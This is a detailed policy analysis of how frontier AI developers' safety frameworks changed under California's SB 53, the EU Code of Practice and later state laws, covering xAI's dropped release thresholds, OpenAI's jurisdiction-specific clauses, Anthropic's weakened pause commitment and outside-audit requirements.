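A company can name a risk in its framework and promise almost nothing about it, so the precision of its promises needs a separate test. Because a developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, the weakest-rule view predicts that a framework written for several laws will contain fewer promises that anyone can check.

xAI offers the best test, because it published two frameworks under the same name six months apart. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December 2025, says that it complies with California's law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June 2026, takes its four main risks and much of its vocabulary from the EU Code and never mentions California.

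In December xAI set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK had to be below 1 in 2. The June text contains neither condition and no numbers to replace them.

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Trains models to refuse; no maximum rate | Less precise |
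| Honesty | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK | Trains against deception; no maximum rate | Less precise |
| Benchmarks | Names five | Names none | Less precise |
| Weapons-making steps that safeguards block | Lists them | Refers to "critical steps" without listing them | Less precise |
| Manipulation | Not covered | One of four main risks | Broader |
| Full risk assessment | No schedule | At least once a year | Firmer |
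| Release decision | Benefits may outweigh a risk that a benchmark shows | Only if risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | Firmer, but with no measure |
| Cyberattacks | Relies on refusals, since models are weaker than professionals | Says models can give attackers real help; adds testing, filters and monitoring | Broader |
| Security of model weights | Encryption, access controls, monitoring | The same, plus a goal naming the attackers to stop, reviewed yearly | Firmer |

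The June text covers more subjects than the December text but is less exact about the ones they share. The change to the release decision is the hardest to judge. In December, xAI said it could override its own numerical limits if it thought a release would do enough good. In June, it promised to go ahead only if the risks were acceptable, which sounds stricter, but it didn't say what would make a risk unacceptable, so an outsider would struggle to show that xAI had broken the promise.

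### How demanding the old numbers were

xAI built the biology and chemistry test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The test mixes harmless questions with restricted ones, and the score shows how often a restricted question gets past the safeguards. It doesn't measure how much the model knows about weapons.

A limit of 1 in 20 gives little protection against a user who keeps trying. Suppose a model answers 5 percent of restricted questions, the most the limit allows, and someone asks 20. If each question has the same independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Real questions aren't independent, so this is only a rough estimate, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon.

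xAI also seems to have had plenty of room to spare. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April while the December framework applied, reports how often two versions of the model complied with harmful requests in chat. The rate was 0 percent for plain requests and at most 2 percent when users tried to trick the model. This was a broader set of harmful questions than the one in the release condition, so the figures are only a rough guide. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks as an agent, the violation rate was 30 percent. Neither release condition applied to that result.

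MASK compares a model's answers to the same question asked neutrally and under pressure to lie. A model could lie under pressure in 49 percent of cases and still meet xAI's condition. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog about the August 2025 version, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful goals of its own. The post on LessWrong called both thresholds "near-meaningless".

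That criticism is largely right, and dropping the numbers probably did little or nothing to make xAI's models more dangerous, but it did make xAI's conduct harder to check. MASK is a public benchmark, so outsiders with access to a model could have tested it against the limit. The biology and chemistry test was internal, but the condition still gave a regulator a specific result to ask for.

### When xAI added and dropped them

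xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy dated 20 August 2025, already contained both numbers in the same words more than a month before California's SB 53 became law, so the law didn't produce them.

An earlier draft had pointed towards tougher limits. In February 2025, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) gave example maximum scores for tests of dangerous knowledge, including 15 percent on a virology test, and said that xAI would set the real figures later. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on that test and the best AI model of the time scored 35.4 percent, so a limit near 15 would have been demanding. By August, xAI had kept the test but dropped the idea of a limit on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, notes that between February and August xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's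 thresholds.

So xAI was already retreating from numbers before California could fine anyone. (The EU duties had begun 18 days before the August policy, so that version wasn't free of every legal influence.)

The December revision is the more direct test of SB 53, because xAI wrote it for that law. Most of the changes were additions. xAI replaced its cutoff for a catastrophe, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with California's lower cutoff of 50 deaths or serious injuries. It described how it protects model weights and said the staff responsible for each risk would also run periodic audits. Some additions were very thin. The law's ten topics include catastrophic risk from a company's own use of its models, and xAI covered this with little more than a sentence promising a review before "extensive rollout".

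But xAI kept both numbers in December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and didn't remove them until six months later. December would have been the obvious time to remove them if xAI feared that exact promises would create liability under the law. Its lawyers could have changed their minds after the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of breaking its own framework, but there is no public evidence that they did.

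### Innocent explanations

The most plausible innocent explanation is that xAI wrote a fuller version for the AI Office. The EU Code requires developers to define measurable risk tiers but to publish at most a summary. xAI says in the June text that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but it doesn't set out any tiers there. They may exist in a document that only the regulator can see. If so, the Code may have made xAI's framework more precise even though xAI now publishes less detail than before.

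This explanation creates a problem in California, where a developer must publish its whole framework and justify any redactions. The June text doesn't appear to mark any redactions. It has the same title as the December text, and nothing in it limits it to Europe. If it did apply only there, and the December text were still xAI's Californian framework, xAI would have split its promises between jurisdictions instead of dropping them, and might avoid the problem.

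The old tests may also have gone out of date. xAI had always said it would revise its benchmarks, and by June it thought AI models could help an attacker much more than it had previously believed. That is a good reason to replace a number, but a weaker reason to remove it without setting a new one.

Finally, xAI may prefer to put figures in the reports that accompany each model, as it did in April. Those reports are useful for showing what one model did, but readers also need a release condition to know which result would have stopped the release.

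SB 53 requires a developer to publish its reasons for a material change, but the June document itself gives none for dropping the numbers.

Google DeepMind had made a similar exchange nine months earlier, in September 2025, when it added manipulation to its framework but became less exact about several older subjects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares that version with the one from February. In the February version, one threshold was an AI that substantially speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. The September version refers only to acceleration from historical rates. Google also merged two cyber thresholds into one and replaced the names of the councils that review its decisions with "appropriate governance function". SB 53 wasn't yet law, so the timing fits European influence better than Californian, though Google may have found its old thresholds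 unworkable.

### Sentences that two companies share

xAI almost certainly did not write all of its June text itself. Two consecutive sentences about residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards), 53 words in total, are identical to two in the framework OpenAI had published 33 days earlier. The two documents also share most of a passage on internal governance and much of one on when to run smaller tests between full assessments.

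OpenAI says that when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, it also considers red-teaming by human experts, consultations with experts and intensive evaluations by third parties. xAI's version of the same sentence includes the red-teaming but omits the consultations and third-party evaluations.

Elsewhere xAI follows the EU Code closely. Its long list of ways to gather information about a risk, from web searches and market analysis to interviews with lay people, is almost unchanged from the Code. The spelling varies with the source, with "analyzing" in a sentence shared with OpenAI and "analysing" in a passage modelled on the Code. Two sections are numbered 2.3, which suggests that someone put the document together quickly.

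The simplest explanation for the two shared residual-risk sentences is that xAI adapted OpenAI's public document, though the companies could have used the same law firm or an unpublished template. METR's example framework is an obvious candidate for a common source, since anyone may copy it, and its August 2025 version uses the same European vocabulary of risk tiers, trigger points and acceptable risk. But the two sentences don't appear in its summary, list of risks or tiers, and those parts are more concrete than xAI's text, with sample thresholds and the safeguards each would require.

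Copying explains xAI's missing risk tiers at least as well as fear of liability does. OpenAI writes that it reviews its risk tiers, and it publishes tiers for three of its four risks. xAI copied the sentence but published no tiers. The companies' wording converged, but xAI committed itself to less than OpenAI did.

### The legal document and the voluntary one

The way two companies divide their promises supports the weakest-rule view more directly. OpenAI says it designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", and OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a separate voluntary policy for practices that go beyond the law.

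The division matters because a company can now say which document California enforces. The Midas Project based its February 2026 accusation on a promise in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary policy. Since 28 May, OpenAI has identified the newer document as its framework under California's law. If OpenAI broke the same promise today, it could argue that the promise was not part of the framework the state enforces. The state would have a harder case, though it could reply that OpenAI says the two documents "together" describe its practices, and could still rely on the ban on misleading statements.

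Some of the wording in OpenAI's legal document is also cautious. OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. It also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. That is good practice, but the sentence doesn't commit the company to doing the same next time.

There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents. A company that has to defend every sentence in court will hesitate to publish half-tested ideas, and safety policies contain many. If regulators could enforce the voluntary policy too, the company might cut it down to the legal minimum. SaferAI's researchers provide some support for this. They had to choose one of Anthropic's two documents to score, and picked the voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive, even though the compliance framework covers some risks that the policy omits.

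This defence works only if the voluntary policy stays ambitious when ambition becomes expensive.

### Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment

When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework in December 2025, it argued that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improved or competition grew. About two months later, it publicly gave up one of its own most important commitments.

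Under earlier versions of its voluntary policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risks from its models at acceptable levels whatever other developers did, which meant pausing if it couldn't. It dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, reasoning that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

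The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. Version 3.0 covers, for example, a model that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that such a model won't make such a catastrophe significantly more likely. That would probably require safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, including very strong security against model theft. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

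Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has a clear lead over its competitors. It will then delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes the lead is significant.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

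If only one competitor uses a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

The argument behind this is serious, because a lone pause might achieve little and a company that publishes a promise it expects to break is misleading people. The promise to delay while in the lead also covers the situation where delay sets Anthropic back least and probably does the most good.

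The other promise is much weaker. Three developers might each promise to be careful once they have strong evidence that the other two are. They would stay careful if they all started that way, but if none did, each could keep its promise indefinitely without slowing down. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. The change also came before the problem it was meant to solve, so competitors learned in advance that Anthropic wouldn't necessarily be careful if others weren't.

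Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the weakening of such pledges across the industry a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its own weakening. SaferAI was milder in its study, noting that Anthropic had explained its reasoning at length, while xAI and Google DeepMind had not explained their changes.

In the same revision, Anthropic added duties to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to have an outside expert review the report if it covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. Anthropic also kept an older requirement that a third party check about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. No mandate in force in 2026 required that check, though Illinois will require something similar from 2028.

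Later revisions have expanded some commitments and narrowed others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, records that since April the company has said it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. It also records that Anthropic now has to show fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance, because the company considers some of the information too sensitive to share so widely.

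The voluntary commitments kept gaining procedures but lost their firmest promise. SB 53 barely applied to this change because Anthropic had put its legal commitments in a different document. Even there, the law would have let Anthropic change them if it published its reasons.

### What became of the Seoul promise to halt

In Seoul, companies promised to halt if they couldn't keep a model's risks below their thresholds, with no condition about competitors. According to SaferAI's study, at least six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, then failed to publish the framework that was supposed to contain those thresholds.

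The Future of Life Institute finds that four companies that did publish, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Google's September 2025 framework, for example, lets the company justify a release partly on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the finding as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

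The EU Code's rule against going ahead with unacceptable risks partly replaces this particular promise, though. OpenAI and xAI both now include a version of the rule in their compliance frameworks, and xAI added its version in the same revision that removed the numbers. Companies used to make their boldest promises about stopping in voluntary policies, but by mid-2026 the version that didn't depend on what competitors did was in documents written for regulators.

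This counts against the weakest-rule view, but how strongly depends on what "acceptable" means. A company that can't reduce a risk could still decide that the risk is acceptable because rivals are already imposing a similar one. If the AI Office allows that reasoning, the European rule will be little firmer than Anthropic's conditional promise.

### Independent scores

SaferAI's researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, and phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". The median total was 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies not adopting what others already did.

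The researchers deliberately set a high standard and acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. They checked only whether a framework contained a commitment, so a company could earn credit for a threshold that was far too lax.

The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts give letter grades in six areas. For one of these, safety frameworks, it borrows indicators and draws on evidence from SaferAI, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent. The table compares the five American developers that both groups assessed.

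| Company | SaferAI total | Institute's framework grade, December 2025 | Institute's framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

Two sets of grades from the Future of Life Institute are the closest available comparison of the same companies before and after a mandate. The institute published the earlier set in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and the later set covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Two companies improved, two got worse and one stayed the same. Their average rose from 1.90 to 1.94 on the usual American scale, where a C is worth 2 points and a B is worth 3.

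That is no measurable change, and the comparison is too rough to detect a small one. Alibaba Cloud rose from F to D- in the same period without publishing a framework, so grade changes of this size can have little to do with what a framework says. The panel also gained a member, and its reviewers could weight the evidence as they chose. Companies had known since September what SB 53 would require, so some of its effect may have come before the December grades.

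SaferAI's study doesn't fill the gap. It describes how xAI's framework changed between February and August 2025 and how Google's had changed by September, but both comparisons end before SB 53 took effect. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates both the compliance framework and the removal of the pause commitment.

Neither group's scores cover xAI's June text, which came out 27 days after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The new text might score higher than its predecessors on SaferAI's criteria. xAI scored 0 percent for protecting its models from theft because its August policy gave no details, and most companies scored 10 percent or less for committing to regular testing. xAI has since written something on both subjects. It would lose credit for the missing thresholds, but they are only a small part of the 65 criteria, so its total could rise even though it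 now makes fewer promises that an outsider can check.

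## Duties and products limited to one jurisdiction

A developer can limit a strict rule in its framework to the jurisdiction that requires it, with a phrase as short as "for models subject to the EU AI Act". It can also withhold a product from that jurisdiction. If separating markets costs little, we would expect companies to do both often, but the cost varies widely between parts of a single framework.

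### Which parts can be divided

| Part of the framework | Easy to divide? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Hard | One long training run produces the model for every market, though late adjustments are cheaper to vary |
| Capability tests | Hard | The result describes the model, and the company still knows it when it sells the model elsewhere |
| Protection of model weights | Hard | A stolen copy works anywhere |
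| Filters and monitoring | Partly | Software can apply them by region, but users can disguise where they are |
| Reports and deadlines | Easy | Each report goes to one named office |
| Oversight bodies | Easy | Each subsidiary can have its own board |
| Release decisions | Easy for hosted models, hard for downloadable ones | A company can refuse customers in one region, but people can copy a file across borders |

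Developers can limit reports to one jurisdiction much more easily than they can limit security. Suppose someone steals a model's weights and nobody gets hurt. According to METR's summary of the laws, a developer that signed the EU Code has five days to tell the AI Office, while California requires a report of unauthorised access to weights only if it leads to death or injury. The developer would investigate the theft once but might report it only to the AI Office.

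A short reporting deadline in one jurisdiction affects other places a little more than the paperwork suggests. A company that may have to report an incident within two days needs staff and systems that notice incidents quickly, and these benefit users everywhere. OpenAI has a single response plan for AI safety incidents and checks afterwards which laws require a report.

Release decisions are easy to divide by jurisdiction, except for downloadable models. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out that a downloadable file can cross Europe's border even if the rules apply only inside it. A developer can withhold a model from one region only while it keeps the weights on its own servers or those of companies it trusts.

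### OpenAI's four clauses

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which serves both California and the EU, has four clauses limited to one jurisdiction.

OpenAI makes a separate legal entity responsible for complying with each regime. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. This gives each regulator a company to pursue. It does not directly help users in Brazil or Japan, but it leaves them no worse off, since both entities follow the same document.

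The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". OpenAI also presents material changes to the framework to that board and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Users outside the EU benefit if the Irish directors object to a problem and OpenAI fixes it everywhere. But the framework doesn't give the Irish board an explicit power to block anything, and the directors could respond to a concern by delaying only the European release.

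The most substantive clause covers model reports, which explain why OpenAI considers a model's risks acceptable. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, it promises to reassess the risks and update the report as appropriate. Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, riskier uses and a serious incident. The promise covers only models subject to the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, but does not require the developer to revise it if an incident later undermines it.

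Most users elsewhere should benefit from this clause anyway. If OpenAI sells the same model in Europe and Japan, a reassessment prompted by European law covers the model Japanese customers use, and OpenAI would struggle to justify fixing a serious fault only for Europeans. The clause does nothing for users of a model that OpenAI doesn't offer in Europe. It may also do little for outside readers, because the Code requires companies to publish at most a summary of these reports.

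In the last clause, OpenAI promises a remediation plan only for failures to follow the EU Code, though it reviews its framework at least once a year for both California and Europe. If staff skipped a test that OpenAI runs for all its models, the plan would benefit users everywhere. OpenAI promises no such plan for a failure that concerns California alone, such as a late summary of the risks from in-house use, which large developers normally send to the state every three months.

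That omission matters less than it seems, because a developer that breaks its own framework already violates Californian law. OpenAI put the remediation promise in the document that serves as its Californian framework, so California could arguably enforce a promise about the EU Code, at least where catastrophic risks are involved.

The four clauses deal with reports, responsibility and oversight, which developers can easily vary by jurisdiction. None of them limits a test, a capability tier or a safeguard to one place. This supports the prediction that developers raise their standards more uniformly in practice than in their documents, although the unpublished version for the AI Office could contain further limits.

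Apart from the choice of who is accountable to California, the clauses all confine European duties to Europe, probably because of how the laws are worded. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) applies the framework duty to a large developer's frontier models regardless of who uses them, while the AI Act covers models on the European market. A clause limiting a safety promise to Californian users would therefore reduce OpenAI's obligations very little.

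### Similar clauses at Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no clause limited to one jurisdiction, and Google has no separate compliance framework. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, tentatively welcomes this, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need to separate their legal and voluntary documents.

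But Google's loose wording gives it some of the same freedom. Google says it will involve outside parties "where required or appropriate", so it could use them where the law requires it and leave them out elsewhere. It also says it "may" update its risk assessments based on what it learns after release. OpenAI's promise to update its reports is firmer but covers only models under the AI Act. The two companies might behave the same way in practice, even though a search of their frameworks for place names would find only OpenAI's limit.

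Microsoft comes closest to following the widest rule everywhere. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), Microsoft promises an initial capability assessment for any model that falls under the frontier rules of at least one law, such as the EU AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A Microsoft model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and offered in Europe would be below the American threshold but above the European one, so Microsoft would assess it, and the results would apply wherever it sold the model. The framework includes New York's RAISE Act even though that law doesn't take effect until January 2027.

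According to the change log, Microsoft revised its framework after the EU Code and the two state laws were completed. It added harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks it tracks. Of the three, only the Code names manipulation, but Microsoft's entry does not limit it to Europe. Five signatories are now known to cover manipulation.

This is unusually direct evidence for the strictest-rule view, because Microsoft connects the change to the new rules. But the commitment is limited, because Microsoft has no thresholds for manipulation and says it is still researching how to test for it and what level of risk to accept. Microsoft also leaves risks that depend heavily on local laws and norms to its wider AI governance programme, so regional differences may exist outside the framework.

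Microsoft says that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can. It places no geographical limit on this promise.

Anthropic's published summaries of its Frontier Compliance Framework mention no duty that applies in only one jurisdiction, but they are only a few sentences long, so such a duty could still exist. Anthropic does have the kind of corporate structure that OpenAI uses to divide responsibility. In a report under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, Anthropic names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of Claude.ai in the EU.

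### Refusing all or part of the Code

A company can also refuse an optional set of rules outright. Meta declined to sign any part of the EU Code, saying that the Code creates legal uncertainty for model developers and includes measures that go far beyond the AI Act.

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and xAI chose to sign only the last. In *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, Shah quotes the company as saying that it supports AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code are "profoundly detrimental to innovation". xAI called the copyright provisions an over-reach.

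Refusing all or part of the Code does not exempt Meta or xAI from the AI Act. Meta must show the Commission that its own methods meet the Act's duties for any systemic-risk model it offers in Europe. xAI can use the Code to show that it meets those duties, but it must find another way to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, which apply to every provider of general-purpose models.

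A company that refuses to sign the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) therefore mostly gives up convenience and certainty. The Code promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. By refusing, Meta can argue that the Act doesn't require some of what the Code adds, such as an assessment of manipulation.

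xAI's choice fits the cost argument fairly well. The safety chapter asks mostly for tests, security and documents, and a company can confine the documents to Europe. Copyright rules affect which data a company collects for training, which is much harder to vary by region. xAI therefore rejected a chapter that would have been hard to keep in Europe. Its stated objection was to what the rules say, however, and cost may not have been the reason.

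Anthropic had less reason to refuse to sign the Code. When it announced that it intended to sign, it said the Code's safety frameworks build on Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Products that reached Europe late

Two of the best-known delays to AI products in Europe in 2024 and 2025 had little to do with AI safety law. In June 2024 Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to delay training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The assistant arrived in March 2025. Apple said the same month that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in Europe, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. European iPhones got the features in spring 2025.

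Privacy law delayed one product and competition law delayed the other. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after both products had arrived in the EU. The delays still show how easily a company can release a product in some jurisdictions and hold it back in others, since Apple and Meta kept offering these products elsewhere.

Anthropic's Mythos models, which have strong hacking abilities, are a better candidate for a delay caused by AI safety rules. Landauro (2026), in *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, reports that Anthropic's cyber models were not yet available in the EU on 17 April. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Anthropic's commitment to the Code required it to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

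If Regnier is right, a signatory can't avoid the Code's risk assessment by keeping a model out of Europe. That reading makes practical sense because someone using the model in another country could still attack European hospitals or power grids. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so despite the spokesman's remark, a company could still argue that they don't cover a model it never meant to sell there.

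Anthropic also restricted Mythos outside Europe. According to Anthropic, it gave an early version to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work, and then to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The US public couldn't use it either. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* argues that staged access for vetted users is what the guidance on mitigating systemic risk suggests. On that view, Anthropic was following the European approach worldwide, and concern about misuse explains the restriction better than reluctance to face European rules.

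OpenAI's behaviour supports the same conclusion. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026) says that since early May the company has worked to equip European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure with its most advanced cyber models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission also got access. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the same Code and faced the same law, so European rules alone can't explain why Anthropic was slower. The companies' models may have posed different risks.

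### An American order and the position in September

In late May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), Commission officials planned to ask Anthropic to give the EU access to Mythos. Days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the company would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

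In mid-June, Anthropic withdrew its newest Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept access to the preview version while ENISA was shut out, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

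About two weeks later Anthropic had permission to restore the newer Mythos 5 to some users, starting with American organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026). MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that Anthropic's offer to ENISA had not yet led to access.

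For at least part of the summer, an American security measure kept Mythos from a European agency that Anthropic had already invited. CEPS complained that the EU had to ask a private company's permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure, and that Washington could end that access overnight.

ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after the company released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). AFP reported in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) that the agency was testing the model, which was still available only to a limited number of approved users. Test access for one agency is much narrower than a European launch, but the model wasn't on general sale elsewhere either.

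European law may even have sped up ENISA's access to Mythos. According to IAPP, Regnier had told reporters that once the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to the model if needed. ENISA got access less than six weeks after those powers began. But ENISA is separate from the AI Office, which appears not to have announced any formal demand for the model. The easing of the American restrictions could explain the timing just as well.

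## Whether later laws copy the stricter rule or soften it

The strictest standard a developer could adopt has changed several times since 2024, because legislatures keep borrowing rules from one another's bills and rewriting them. Sometimes they choose the tougher version and sometimes the milder one. For example, three American state bills, the EU Code and SB 315 all called for an outside check on developers at some stage, but only the EU Code and SB 315 kept it.

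### The outside check, from SB 1047 to SB 315

California's SB 1047 was the most ambitious of these texts. According to CSIS, it would have placed duties on developers, operators of large computing clusters and third-party auditors, and it included a power to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy pushback from industry.

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 partly because a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That concern doesn't explain how SB 53, which he signed a year later, differs from the vetoed bill. SB 53 is also aimed at the largest models and companies, and legislators even cut a clause that would have had the Attorney General report to them on dangerous smaller developers. SB 53 did drop the shutdown requirement and the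 duties on computing providers, which companies had reason to oppose.

The report that Newsom commissioned after the veto, published in June 2025, proposed that independent experts test models. SB 53 had no outside check until legislators added one in July, and they removed it before the bill reached the governor in September. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also had an outside check, but the bill lost it before the governor signed in December. CSIS links both removals to industry and describes the opposition in New York as fierce.

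The drafters of the EU Code faced similar pressure but conceded less. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them do it themselves, so companies argued that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's working-group chairs, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code of July 2025 kept the outside evaluation requirement, with two exceptions. The drafters may have found it easier to keep because a developer that disliked it could decline to sign, as Meta did.

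Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, but it is less clear why the requirement survived there. The politics had shifted since 2025, partly because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in Washington in April 2026. Some of the industry had also changed its position. Khan (2026) describes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* how OpenAI published a plan on 2 June for a federal law that called for yearly independent audits and praised SB 315 by name. The plan appeared only about a month before the signing, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted while legislators were writing the bill.

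The Illinois audit is also less demanding than what the California report proposed. The California report proposed that outside experts test the model, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law and its own framework. CSIS nevertheless treats outside testing and auditing as one issue.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubts that even this will work for long. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are still minimal for frontier AI, and the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the company can hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble, restrained only by the distant threat of a lawsuit. CSIS worries instead that penalties on auditors could scare off the small independent groups that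 now do this work.

Other states haven't settled on either the stricter or the softer rule. Michigan's pending bill would require an outside check, while Massachusetts's would require only disclosure. Virginia considered licensing independent verifiers but ordered a study instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### What New York changed to match California

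New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about three months after SB 53 became law, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The table compares earlier versions of the bill with the result, using details from CSIS and Gluck.

| Subject | Earlier New York versions | RAISE Act as amended | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Required | Describe any use of third parties | Softer |
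| Release of high-risk models | Prohibited | No prohibition | Softer |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision | Softer, and softer than California |
| Deaths that make a catastrophe | At least 100 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Stricter |
| Loss of control | Not covered | Covered | Stricter |
| Link between developer and harm | Harm must be a "probable consequence" | Model must "materially contribute" | Stricter |
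| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Stricter |

When New York matched its law to California's, it widened the definition of a catastrophe but weakened what companies must do to prevent one. The weakening matters more, because the wider definition mostly adds to what companies must cover in their frameworks, while the dropped ban on releasing high-risk models would have limited what they could sell.

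New York also narrowed the range of models its law covers. An earlier version included distilled models, meaning cheaper ones trained on a stronger model's outputs, if the computing cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 prompted legislators to include them, and that legislators then realised other techniques could also produce small, dangerous models. If that was their reasoning, they responded to a gap in the rule by removing it rather than broadening it.

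New York stayed stricter than California mostly on administration. The 72 hours start when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so it can't wait for certainty. A large developer may not build or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. A privately held developer must name everyone who owned 5 percent or more of it in the past five years. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day. Developers must also describe their practices "in detail" and pay for the office that supervises them, which can write rules. New York is more lenient toward universities, whose academic research it exempts.

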